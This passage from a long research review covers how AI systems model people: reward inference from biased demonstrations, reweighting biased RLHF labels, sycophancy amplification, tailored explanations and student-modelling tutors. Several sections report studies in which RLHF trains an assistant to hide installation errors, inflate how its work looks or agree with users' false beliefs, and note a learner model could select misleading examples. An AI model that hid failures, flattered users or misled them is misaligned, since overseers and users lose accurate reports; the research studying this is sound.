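1. A neural network takes a map and a reward function as input and predicts how the person will behave. The agent adjusts the network until its predictions match her behaviour in the tasks with known rewards.
2. In a new task, the agent keeps the network fixed and adjusts its guess about the reward function until the network predicts what she did.

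If no rewards are known, the agent has to learn the planner and the rewards together, while keeping the planner close to optimal.

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximated planning, and the accuracy lost by using it instead of an exact calculation far outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that agents would need a compromise between learning from data and using what psychologists already know about biases.

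*Supervised Reward Inference* later avoided this loss by leaving out the planner. One network condenses a set of demonstrations into a numerical summary of the task, and a second uses this summary to predict the reward in any situation. On a version of Shah and colleagues' grid benchmark, this approach recovered nearly all the available reward for every type of simulated person. It matched or beat their method in every condition, using about 5,000 examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards.

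The same study tested the approach on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations per task and 10,000 situations per task labelled with their rewards. In one test, the demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Robots trained with standard imitation methods ended no closer to the goal than they started.

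In other demonstrations, the arm reached for a point away from the goal, in the extreme case the goal's mirror image. The system could still learn near-optimal behaviour if different goals produced different movements. Knowing the rewards can therefore resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because it reveals whether the person plans to increase reward or reduce it.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on the task. These are the results for demonstrations in which the arm circled around a wrong position:

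| Training tasks | Labelled situations per task | Distance closed when reaching | Distance closed when picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 93% | 78% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 81% | 50% |
| 80 | 100 | 50% | 2% |

A program can supply 12.8 million reward labels in a simulator, but people would have to supply them outside one. The labels also have to cover the situations that the robot will later explore. When the labels did not cover them, the system sometimes inferred high rewards in the wrong places, and the robot went there.

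*Supervised Reward Inference* also proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the method does as well as the behaviour allows. The guarantee holds only if new users behave like those in the training data. Even then, the method can't resolve real ambiguity. If a gesture fits two goals equally well, the ideal system predicts the average of their rewards.

### Giving less weight to biased labels

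Developers of language models rarely know the true reward of an answer, so RLHF relies on human preferences instead and can magnify any bias in them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the case where labellers favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. The reward model learns to score agreement more highly. Tuning then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(tuning strength × score) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model agrees 40% of the time before tuning, and agreement scores 1 point more than correction. After tuning, it will agree 64% of the time at a strength of 1 and 93% at a strength of 3.

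Horter and colleagues try to stop such bias before it reaches the reward model. A second language model, the judge, estimates how likely it is that each preference reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β separately for each label:

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*k* × (threshold − bias score)))

The main experiment used a *k* of 30 and a threshold of 0.4. A label with a bias score of 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, one with a score of 0.4 gets 0.5, and one with a score of 0.6 gets 0.002. So in practice the formula mostly keeps or discards labels. It does not reverse a biased preference or describe the direction of the error.

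The experiment used a collection of questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. Each had a sound answer and a biased one. Horter and colleagues simulated the labellers by marking the biased answer as preferred in three labels out of four, then tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. They tested it on 2,900 new questions. Before tuning, it chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time. After tuning with different proportions of biased labels, it did so this often:

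| Biased labels per sound label | Fixed β of 1 | β adjusted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, labels that were 75% biased produced a model that was about 98% biased, the kind of amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe. Other fixed values and random values of β did no better because they didn't separate sound labels from biased ones. Tuning with the adjusted β also improved a newer model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%.

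The judge has to assess the labeller's answer as well as the question. Someone with statistical training may answer the Linda problem correctly, and her label is then especially useful. On a smaller test set of 21 questions, scoring only the chosen answer gave 54.6% accuracy, while scoring only how likely the question was to trigger a bias gave 9.4%, no better than a fixed β. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set was so small.

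### How much depends on the judge?

The judge in the main experiment was another version of Mistral-7B. Shown one sound answer and one biased answer, it identified the biased one 82.2% of the time, but its accuracy varied between biases. For the 21 biases on which it was more than 85% accurate, tuning with the adjusted β yielded a share of sound answers over 80 percentage points higher than tuning with a fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 point.

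Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores. Even when the noise cut the judge's accuracy to 57%, the adjusted values of β still favoured sound labels over biased ones on balance. The researchers did not retrain the language model for this test, so the result doesn't show how well a model tuned with such a poor judge would perform.

The judge's accuracy of 82.2% also relied on having some correct answers. For each bias, the researchers checked the judge against 20 annotated examples and reversed its scores if it tended to get the direction wrong. With so small a sample, this correction could reverse scores that were pointing the right way. A judge that is right 60% of the time would get fewer than half of 20 examples right about one time in eight.

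No people labelled anything in these experiments, and every question had an answer the researchers could call sound. Real labellers' errors may also change over time. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) model workers who check an AI system's answers and are paid for accuracy. As the system improves, checking makes a difference less often, so the employer has to pay more and more to keep the workers attentive. A judge calibrated on careful workers might later have to assess careless ones. Yin and colleagues suggest deliberately inserting wrong AI answers to questions whose correct answers the employer knows, and paying a bonus to workers who catch them.

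The most basic objection to the method is that it lets a language model overrule people about their own preferences. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret feedback only where long-standing psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

This defence is convincing for the Linda problem, where one answer is logically impossible. It is weaker for another bias they tested, the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something only because of the money or effort already spent on it. A person who finishes a dull course she has paid for may be making this mistake, or she may value finishing what she starts. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the identification problem arises again, and the judge's answer depends on the assumptions it learned in training.

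### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

Some misleading feedback comes from sound reasoning about incomplete information. In a 2017 experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes praised it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. An agent that knew what they thought they saw could correctly learn that they wanted the ball grasped.

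Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add this belief to the Boltzmann formula. The person compares two records of an AI's work, and the probability that she prefers the first is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (believed value of the first − believed value of the second)))

The believed value is an average over everything that she thinks might have happened, weighted by how likely she considers it.

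In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. The user sees one log with an error and one without. She thinks the clean log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, so she values it at −3, the average of −6 and 0. With a β of 1, she prefers the clean log 88% of the time. If the assistant did hide a failure, standard RLHF treats her choice as a preference for the hidden failure, and the assistant learns to hide errors.

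Lang and colleagues proved that when standard RLHF leads to the wrong behaviour in this way, the AI makes its work look better than it is more often than an ideal AI would, sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is, or does both. They compare the second behaviour to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record.

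An algorithm that knows the user's beliefs interprets her choice differently. It learns only that hiding a failure and not trying have an average value of −3, which is 2 points better than a visible failure. The hidden failure could be worth −6 and not trying 0, or the other way round. If no other feedback distinguishes the two, the algorithm can't learn which is right, even from unlimited data of this kind.

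This ambiguity affected experiments by Lang and colleagues, who tested four versions of two installation tasks with a simulated user. Standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a variant given the user's beliefs found it in three versions. In the fourth, the assistant hid errors, which the method is meant to prevent. In one of the three successes, the feedback also did not determine which behaviour was best, and the researchers attribute that result to luck.

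### From beliefs about events to beliefs about features

People don't usually assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole:

true value = sum over features of (amount present × how much she likes the feature)

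her score = sum over features of (amount she believes is present × how much she likes the feature)

If the agent knows what a person believes about each item she scores, it can use her scores to write a set of equations for how much she values each feature. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a reviewer values valid code at 2 and a security hole at −3.

| Code | What it contains | What she believes it contains | Her score |
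|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid code | Valid code | 2 |
| B | Valid code with a hole | Valid code | 2 |
| C | Valid code with a hole | Valid code with a hole | −1 |

Suppose the agent has only her scores for A and B. If it assumes that she sees everything, it concludes that holes are harmless, since B scored the same as A. If it knows that she missed the hole in B, it can tell that neither score is evidence about holes. Any value for a hole would fit the scores, including a large positive one, so an agent that picked an arbitrary solution could still write insecure code.

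Adding C solves the problem for the agent that knows her beliefs. It subtracts 2 from −1 and gets the correct value of −3 for a hole. The agent that assumes she sees everything now has two conflicting scores for what it considers the same kind of code. Its best fit to all three scores values a hole at −1.5, half the true harm. So the reviewer can keep missing some holes without misleading an agent that knows which ones she misses, as long as she notices at least one.

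In general, the agent can't distinguish between two sets of likes and dislikes if both would lead her to give the same scores, even when they give some behaviour different true values. This ambiguity disappears if the agent can reproduce the features of every possible behaviour by adding and subtracting the combinations of features she believed she saw. Prior knowledge can replace some data. For example, an agent needs a child's reactions to four stories to learn how much she likes four features, but three stories are enough if it already knows that her liking for scary stories is exactly the opposite of her liking for moral lessons.

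All this requires the agent to know what the person believes, which is a demanding requirement. Lang and colleagues proved that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred values, which resembles Hong and colleagues' encouraging bound. Lang and Forré relax the requirement further, so that the agent's model need not match the person's own features if it can represent every combination of true values and scores that those features allow.

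Lang and Forré suggest building a broader model of the human evaluator from the internal representations of a large AI model. Researchers have found that simple linear calculations can turn these representations into concepts that people recognise, so the representations may contain the features that a human evaluator uses. But a broader model can never leave less ambiguity about what the person wants than the true model does, and it may leave more, so the agent may need more varied feedback. The proposal is theoretical, and Lang and Forré leave testing it to future work.

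## Does modelling the person who receives an explanation make an AI system easier to understand?

An agent that explains itself is teaching a person how it behaves, so its user model has to represent what she currently believes about it. Research on this subject often runs together three separate claims:

- People can inspect an agent more easily if it has an explicit user model, because its assumptions about them are written down.
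- An agent can choose better explanations if it models what the listener believes.
- People can teach an agent more easily if they can predict what it will do.

Most of the experiments with people test whether modelling the listener leads to better explanations. The evidence for the other two claims is indirect.

### Choosing a demonstration

An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning, and lists policy summaries as one of four ways to explain a whole policy. A policy summary is typically a handful of demonstrations, and machine teaching is one way to choose them.

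*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses the example of a robot that delivers packages. In a simplified version, the robot loses 1 point for each step and 3 for crossing a patch of mud. A person knows the penalty for a step, but thinks the penalty for mud is equally likely to be 3 or 6. The robot can show her one of three trips. It assumes that she sees it as Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, so it can use Bayes' rule to predict what she would believe after seeing each trip.

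| Trip | Probability of this route if mud costs 3 | Probability if mud costs 6 | Her belief in the true cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mud, and the robot goes straight | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Avoiding the mud takes 2 extra steps, and the robot goes around | 73% | 98% | 43% |
| Avoiding the mud takes 4 extra steps, and the robot goes through | 73% | 12% | 86% |

She learns nothing from the trip without mud. The two-step detour is the better route under either mud penalty, but a robot with the 6-point penalty takes it more reliably, so seeing this trip shifts her belief slightly toward the wrong penalty. The best route depends on the penalty only when the detour takes four steps, so the robot shows her that trip.

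The robot can't see whether she drew the right conclusion, so it tests her. It shows her a map on which avoiding the mud takes five extra steps and asks which way it will go. Suppose someone who has learned the true cost answers "through the mud" 90% of the time, and someone who thinks mud costs 6 answers "around it" 90% of the time. The robot initially estimates an 86% chance that she has learned the true cost. If she answers "around it", the estimate falls to 41%. The robot then gives her the correct answer, uses its new estimate to choose the best demonstration, and tests her again.

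In the full method, the penalty for mud can take any value, so the robot can't list every belief the learner might hold. Instead, it uses a particle filter, which represents these beliefs with weighted sample points called particles. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, the penalty for mud must be at least twice the penalty for a step. The filter treats all particles that meet this condition as equally good, and cuts the weight of the others exponentially with their distance from it. Those particles can regain weight if the learner later fails a test. The team's earlier methods treated each lesson as learned, so they could not handle a failed test that contradicted this.

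### Does testing people along the way help?

In earlier work, Lee and colleagues chose every demonstration in advance. People did better on the concepts taught last but worse on those taught first, perhaps because the lessons moved on too quickly. For the 2024 study, they recruited 206 people online and analysed results from 204, in three equal groups. The first group saw only demonstrations chosen in advance. The second also took a test after each lesson and learned whether their answers were right. The third did the same, but anyone who failed a test received more demonstrations and tests until they got it right. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same for every group.

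Participants then predicted the agent's route in new situations. The average regret of their answers was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full method. The 43% reduction from demonstrations alone to the full method was significant, but the group given tests and feedback did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the gain came from the harder of two games, in which the agent could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. Regret in that game fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

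People taught with the full method did not rate their understanding of the agent significantly higher than people taught with other methods. The teaching method also had no significant effect on how people rated the helpfulness of each lesson or their own attention. In the skateboard game, people who had tests without further demonstrations found the teaching less usable than people who had no tests, and several asked for more demonstrations.

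The experiment shows that responding to people's mistakes helped them. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the user model, because the demonstrations chosen in advance also relied on a model of how people learn. Practice with feedback might help people regardless of how the agent models them. A stricter comparison would give another group the same number of extra tests on randomly chosen concepts, much as Callaghan and colleagues matched the timing of their learner's corrections.

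### Who should choose the examples?

*Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) describes AI Teacher, a system that represents a user's beliefs about a robot's policy as probabilities over 24 to 32 candidate policies. It searches for a sequence of demonstrations that would bring those beliefs closest to the real policy, instead of picking the best demonstration one at a time. Users can also choose what to see by setting up a situation and asking what the robot would do in it.

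Twenty-four people studied three simulated robots, which did rescue work, moved around a room and sorted recycling. Each participant used a different method for each robot: demonstrations chosen by an earlier algorithm, situations chosen by the participant, or a mixture of the system's demonstrations and the participant's situations. With every method, they could see 25 examples of the robot's actions.

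The teaching method had no significant effect on how well people predicted the robots' actions (p = 0.17) or ranked their objectives (p = 0.22). Average prediction scores were higher with the mixture than with the earlier algorithm's demonstrations for all three robots. The largest gap was for the recycling robot, at 90% against 68%, but only eight people used each method with each robot. People who chose all their own examples did about as well as those given the mixture. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that users may recognise gaps in their own knowledge better than the user model can predict them. If so, letting people ask questions could take less computing than modelling their beliefs.

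### Asking people what they expect

*AI Teacher* also quizzed people, but it did not use their answers to update its estimate of their beliefs. *PPS* (Personalized Policy Summarization; Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024) did use quiz answers to update this estimate. Its system shows the user a situation and asks what the robot will do next. It picks the question whose answer should best reveal which candidate policy the user has in mind, then chooses demonstrations to suit that user.

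The system also allows for demonstrations that she doesn't understand:

new belief = *p* × (belief after Bayes' rule) + (1 − *p*) × (old belief)

Here *p* is the probability that she understands a demonstration. It starts at 0.5 and then follows the share of quiz questions she has answered correctly. If understanding a demonstration would raise her belief from 50% to 86%, the system initially predicts a rise to only 68%.

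Qian and colleagues first tested whether the quizzes could identify what people believed. They gave 33 people a written description of a robot's goals, then asked each of them 12 questions. The system found the policy that matched the description for 12 people in a rescue task and for 2 in a navigation task. Random guessing among the 32 navigation policies would be right for about one person. For another 7 people in the rescue task and 12 in the navigation task, the system chose a policy that took the same action as the right one in about 96% of situations. Some of the failures may have come from the people, whose answers in the navigation task matched the description only half the time, perhaps because they had not absorbed it.

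The main experiment had 30 participants, all students. They learned how a robot behaved, then heard that a software update might have changed its behaviour. Each participant saw six demonstrations of the new behaviour, with six quiz questions in between. The system used the quiz answers to choose demonstrations for half of the participants and ignored the answers for the other half. Because both groups took quizzes, the experiment isolates the effect of personalisation better than most studies do.

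People with personalised demonstrations were better at ranking the robot's objectives. They scored 86% against 71% in the navigation task and 88% against 77% in the rescue task, which Qian and colleagues report as a significant improvement. They also scored higher when predicting single actions.

Personalisation helped in the navigation task even though the quizzes had rarely identified the exact policy. An approximate estimate may be enough, since the nearest wrong policy was so similar to the right one. But the personalised demonstrations were also more varied, and variety alone might have helped. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some people demonstrations chosen for somebody else.

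### Simulated learners

Developers often test such methods on simulated learners before recruiting people, so it matters how closely the simulations match human learning. *Modeling human learning of demonstration-based explanations for user-centric explainable AI* (Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2024) compares a simulated learner with data from Lee and colleagues' participants. The learner has an "understanding factor", which sets how much of the weight in each update goes to beliefs that fit the demonstration. At 1, the learner rules out every belief that conflicts with the demonstration, while at 0.8 a fifth of the weight remains on those beliefs. Feedback raises the factor until the next concept begins.

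Jayaraman and colleagues adjusted the simulated learner's settings by hand for each participant until it ended up with about as much knowledge of the robot's rewards as that person had shown in the final tests. The simulated learner could also reproduce the results of someone who struggled with the first concept and then did very well. This shows that the model is flexible enough to describe different people, but not that it can predict how a new person will learn. To test that, they would have to choose the settings using a person's early answers and then predict the later ones.

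Researchers have also begun to use AI models that handle both text and images as stand-ins for human learners. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) used such models to repeat earlier experiments in which people classified cases with AI advice, and checked whether the types of explanation ranked in the same order for the models as for people. In a task based on short biographies, the models were already so accurate without advice that explanations could improve their results very little, so the study took its main results on AI advice from a different task. Stand-ins that are already this accurate without advice have the same drawback as the language-model judges that Poché and colleagues tested.

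### Explaining only the differences

A robot that plans a route may know things that the person receiving its explanation does not. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that the robot should compare its model of the task with the person's and tell her about the differences that matter. They argue against justifying the plan purely in terms of the robot's own knowledge, and call such an explanation a "soliloquy".

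Suppose a rescue robot takes an eight-minute route through a damaged building. The commander's old map shows a five-minute route along a corridor, so the robot's choice looks like a mistake. In fact rubble blocks the corridor, a wall has fallen elsewhere and two distant rooms have flooded. The robot needs to mention only the rubble, because with that one change its route becomes the best on her map too. More formally, an explanation is complete if it changes the person's model so that

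cost of the robot's plan in her updated model = cost of the best plan in her updated model

A minimally complete explanation does this with as few changes as possible, but a later explanation can undo it. If the robot mentions the fallen wall while explaining another trip, the commander may decide that it should have gone through the gap on the first trip, unless she also knows about the rubble behind the gap. A "monotonic" explanation includes enough facts to stay valid whatever she learns later.

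Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas in two small studies. In the first, 22 students played the robot and marked up a teammate's outdated map to justify a plan. The 12 who weren't told to be brief mostly listed every difference. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can therefore produce this kind of explanation, but they don't do so by default.

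In the second study, 27 people judged whether a robot's plans were the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation judged correctly in the great majority of cases. They could also tell when an explanation proved only that the plan would work. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

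These results show that people can use such explanations, but not how much the explanations improved their judgement, because no group went without them. The robot also had a perfect user model, since the researchers had given participants the map. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) both point out that the original method assumes the agent knows the person's model. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) adds that the method treats the person as perfectly rational. In a real building, a commander might overlook a route that is plainly on her map, and telling her about the rubble would not correct that mistake.

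### Choosing examples for an image classifier

People also misjudge AI systems that do not plan. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) studied an image classifier that sometimes made mistakes, such as labelling a barn as a flagpole. They showed people a picture and two possible labels, and asked which one the AI had chosen.

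Their method, Bayesian teaching, picks examples from the AI's training data according to this rule:

P(showing these examples) ∝ P(learner predicts the AI's label | picture, examples)

This is the pedagogic person's rule from Shafto and colleagues' recursion with α = 1, except that the AI is now the teacher and the "learner" is a second neural network that stands in for the human. If the AI labelled the barn a flagpole, the method favours two barns and two flagpoles that would lead the second network to label it a flagpole too. Full explanations also included saliency maps, which highlight the parts of each image that most influenced the AI.

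The researchers compared 76 people who saw only the picture with 66 who had the full explanation. They predicted the AI's label correctly this often:

| | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Pictures the AI got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Pictures the AI got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the AI saw what they saw. The explanation made them more likely to expect mistakes, which improved their overall accuracy because two-thirds of the AI's classifications in the experiment were wrong. Most useful classifiers are wrong less often. If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, the explanation would lower people's overall accuracy from 80% to 75%. It would raise accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 36% of the time. A user who most needs to catch errors might still accept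 lower overall accuracy.

Across all 631 participants, saliency maps helped people predict the AI's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. Showing examples had no significant effect in itself. Examples selected using the model of the learner helped people more than random ones when the AI was right, but not significantly more when it was wrong. Most of the gain in spotting errors therefore came from the maps. Yang and colleagues derived these maps from the same theory, but they note that the result is mathematically equivalent to an existing method, so a developer could produce the maps without modelling a learner.

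The second network was also the same for everyone. It represented people in general and contained no information about the individual, whereas Personalized Policy Summarization used quizzes to learn about each person.

### Tailored and generic explanations since 2025

Language models can now write a different explanation for every user, but a generic one can already be useful. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree to imitate an agent, then had a language model put the relevant branch into words. The system had no model of the reader, yet people who read its explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately and found the explanations as helpful as a human expert's. Tailored explanations would have to do better than these to justify the extra work.

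Recent comparisons have not clearly shown that modelling the recipient makes an AI system easier to understand. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) adapted explanations of task plans for AI experts, task experts and non-experts. People tended to rate their understanding higher after the adapted explanation than after the initial one, but a second explanation of the same plan might have this effect even if it were no better suited to them. Other participants tried to identify which type of reader each explanation was for. In a construction scenario, they were right for 55% of the explanations written for task experts, 44% of those for AI experts and 37% of those for non-experts. The last figure is close to the one in three expected by chance, so some of the tailoring was evidently too slight to notice.

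*Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. People accepted recommendations less often, and were less satisfied with them, when the system chose when to show structured explanations than when it always showed them. Choosing when to show them also did not significantly increase satisfaction compared with giving no explanation. However, accepting a recommendation does not necessarily mean making a good decision, and choosing when to show an explanation is a different task from working out what the user believes.

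*PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises its explanations after feedback from the user and checks them for errors. In healthcare and finance examples, the explanations were more complete and closer to the requested style than those produced without the checks. Completeness and style are properties of the text, and improving them may not help a reader predict what the AI will do.

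The evidence for anticipating a specific mistake is more promising. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared ordinary explanations of an AI's choice with ones that contrasted it with another option. Depending on the version, the other option was the answer the system predicted the person would give, the answer she had actually given, or a random one. The study found that anticipating misconceptions can improve people's own decision-making. An agent using this approach needs to predict only one likely wrong answer, rather than model everything the person believes.

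Another study suggests that what a person knows about the question may matter more than their general profile. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged a language model's answers and said how familiar they were with each problem. Those who thought they might solve it with more time did best with an explanation that gave points both for and against the answer. They were right 64% of the time, but still accepted 36% of the wrong answers. People who already knew the solution did very well with only a summary of the model's reasoning. An agent could therefore ask users how well they know a problem before it explains its answer. But the study only compared people afterwards, and did not test a system that chose the explanation format for them.

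*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) proposes a way to tailor explanations to a group instead of an individual. Designers first study how ordinary users approach a task such as spotting fake reviews, then express the AI's reasons in those terms, and finally test the explanations with people.

### Trust without accuracy

An explanation that suits the listener might simply be more persuasive, whether or not the agent is right. Yang and colleagues found that their model of the learner could predict both which examples would help people and which would mislead them, at least for pictures that the AI classified correctly. An agent with such a model could therefore choose misleading examples.

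The tailoring studies from 2025 and 2026 give little direct evidence on this risk, because they mainly measured ratings, acceptance or the quality of the text. Research on generic explanations shows why these measures are not enough. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts that explained an AI's output, with and without added text from a language model. The text raised their trust and their sense of understanding, but the study did not test whether they actually understood. People with a master's degree or higher gained about as much as those without one, so there was no sign that education level called for different explanations. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of AI-generated answers, one objectively better than the other, and found that their trust did not always match the answers' quality. Zhang and colleagues observed that people without specialist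 knowledge struggled to spot invented facts in an explanation.

More explanation does not always bring more trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Neither full explanations nor ones that contrasted the agent's action with an alternative produced significantly more trust than no explanation. People who read full explanations were less confident that the system was correct than people who received no explanation. Lower confidence could be an improvement if the system makes many mistakes. Such mixed results are common, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), which cites a survey that found explanations had inconsistent effects on trust, understanding and performance.

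Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that accuracy can also rise without people feeling that they understand any better. A developer who relied on the participants' ratings would have concluded that the full method had no benefit. Tests of tailored explanations should therefore measure trust separately for when the agent is right and when it is wrong.

### Are predictable agents easier to teach?

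An agent can avoid the need for an explanation by doing what people expect. In the second of their 2018 studies, Chakraborti and colleagues sometimes had the robot follow the plan that looked best on the person's map. People then asked for an explanation about a third of the time, considerably less often than for plans that looked wrong to them. But predictability was expensive for the robot:

| Robot's plan | Average number of facts to explain | Average cost of the plan |
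|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the person expects | None | 16 |

Unfamiliar behaviour also made one of Qian and Unhelkar's robots hard to understand. Many people had the most difficulty with the navigation robot, which sometimes drove backwards unexpectedly. It had only 400 possible states, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot.

These studies show that people find predictable agents easier to understand, but nobody in them was teaching the robot. The closest evidence on teaching comes from Göpfert and colleagues, whose participants got better with practice at teaching the nearest-neighbour algorithm but not the decision tree. The two algorithms also learned in different ways, so predictability may not explain the difference. A direct test would have people teach two agents that learn equally well from the same examples but differ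 in how predictably they act.

### Is an agent with a user model easier to inspect?

The closest evidence on inspection is about an agent's model of the world, not of the user. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to make coffee in a simple video game, then moved, blocked or removed objects so that it failed or worked inefficiently. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of each attempt. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with an image of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to act correctly. This group identified the cause of the problem significantly more often than the others. They also reported more trust and less mental effort.

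The agent's expectations were probably clearer than usual because Singh and colleagues deliberately trained it on fixed layouts. They suggest that people could use the images to rearrange the world and so control the agent, but this is still a hypothesis.

Users could in principle inspect an agent's model of them in the same way. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that records its past interactions with each user and uses that record to estimate what would be new to her. If she could read the record, she might see why the agent had left something out, and she might find mistakes. In Qian and colleagues' first test, the system's best guess about what people expected often did not match what they had been told, and showing them that guess would have let them correct it. To test whether seeing the user model also helps people predict the agent,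 an experiment could show the model to only half the participants.

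## Does a model of the student help an AI tutor teach better?

An AI tutor teaches a subject such as algebra rather than its own behaviour, so its user model is a model of the student. A tutor that tracks what the student knows can skip that material and go straight to what she has misunderstood, provided it identifies the misunderstanding correctly. In simulations, a tutor that plans around a student model teaches much faster than one that picks lessons at random. It is much less clear that tracking each student improves on a good standard lesson. A direct test in November 2026 found no benefit from explaining people's own errors to them.

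### Teaching as planning

Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues (2016), in *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, treat teaching as a POMDP, like the tiger problem. The hidden state is what the student currently believes, and her answers are the observations, like the tiger's growls. Unlike the tiger's position, her beliefs can change with each lesson.

In one of their tasks, the letters A to F stand for the numbers 0 to 5, and the student has to work out which is which. The tutor can show an example, such as A + B = 1. It can ask a quiz question without revealing the answer, or ask a question and then correct her. The model sets the time for these actions at 7, 6.6 and 12 seconds, based on how long people took. The tutor wants her to master the letters as quickly as possible, so it compares actions roughly like this:

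expected time = length of the action + average over her possible answers of (lowest expected time from then on)

The tutor searches two actions ahead, then estimates the remaining time as 66 seconds multiplied by the probability that the student has not yet learned the letters. If this probability is 50%, the estimate is 33 seconds. An example that takes 7 seconds and lowers the probability to 20% gives an expected total of 7 + 13.2, or 20.2 seconds. A quiz takes 6.6 seconds and teaches her nothing, so the estimate stays at 33 on average and the total is 39.6. A quiz is worthwhile only if the tutor looks beyond it, because her answer may change which example the tutor should show next.

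### Three models of how students learn

The tutor needs a model of learning to predict how an example will affect the student. Rafferty and colleagues compared three such models. Suppose the tutor shows A + B = 1 and then A + C = 2. Each equation fits 48 of the 720 possible codes, and six codes fit both.

- A *memoryless* student believes one code at a time. If the second example contradicts it, she switches to any of the 48 codes that fit that example, and will probably violate the first.
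- A student *with memory* also believes one code at a time, but she remembers the previous two examples, so she switches to one of the six.
- A *continuous* student considers all the codes at once and rules out those that conflict with an example, which leaves her undecided between the six.

All three models allow for students making slips and ignoring examples. In experiments with people on this task and a task about guessing number rules, Rafferty and colleagues found that planned teaching could speed up learning compared with simpler baselines.

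Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, repeated the simulations but not the experiments with people. They ran each pairing of tutor and simulated student 50 times. These are the median teaching times in seconds for the letter task:

| Tutor | Memoryless student | Student with memory | Continuous student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks actions at random | 937 | 111 | 69 |
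| Shows the most informative example, never asks | 462 | 42 | 42 |
| Plans for a memoryless student | about 320 | 63 | 42 |
| Plans for a student with memory | 466 | 42 | 42 |
| Plans for a continuous student | 795 | 42 | 42 |

The second tutor in the table shows whichever example would most reduce a continuous student's uncertainty. It has a general model of how students learn but ignores how the individual is doing. It still matched the best planners for two of the three kinds of student. In the number task, planning did far better than this rule in the original simulations, but Brückner and Nioche found no clear overall advantage for planning. Most of the saving in these simulations therefore came from choosing good examples for students in general.

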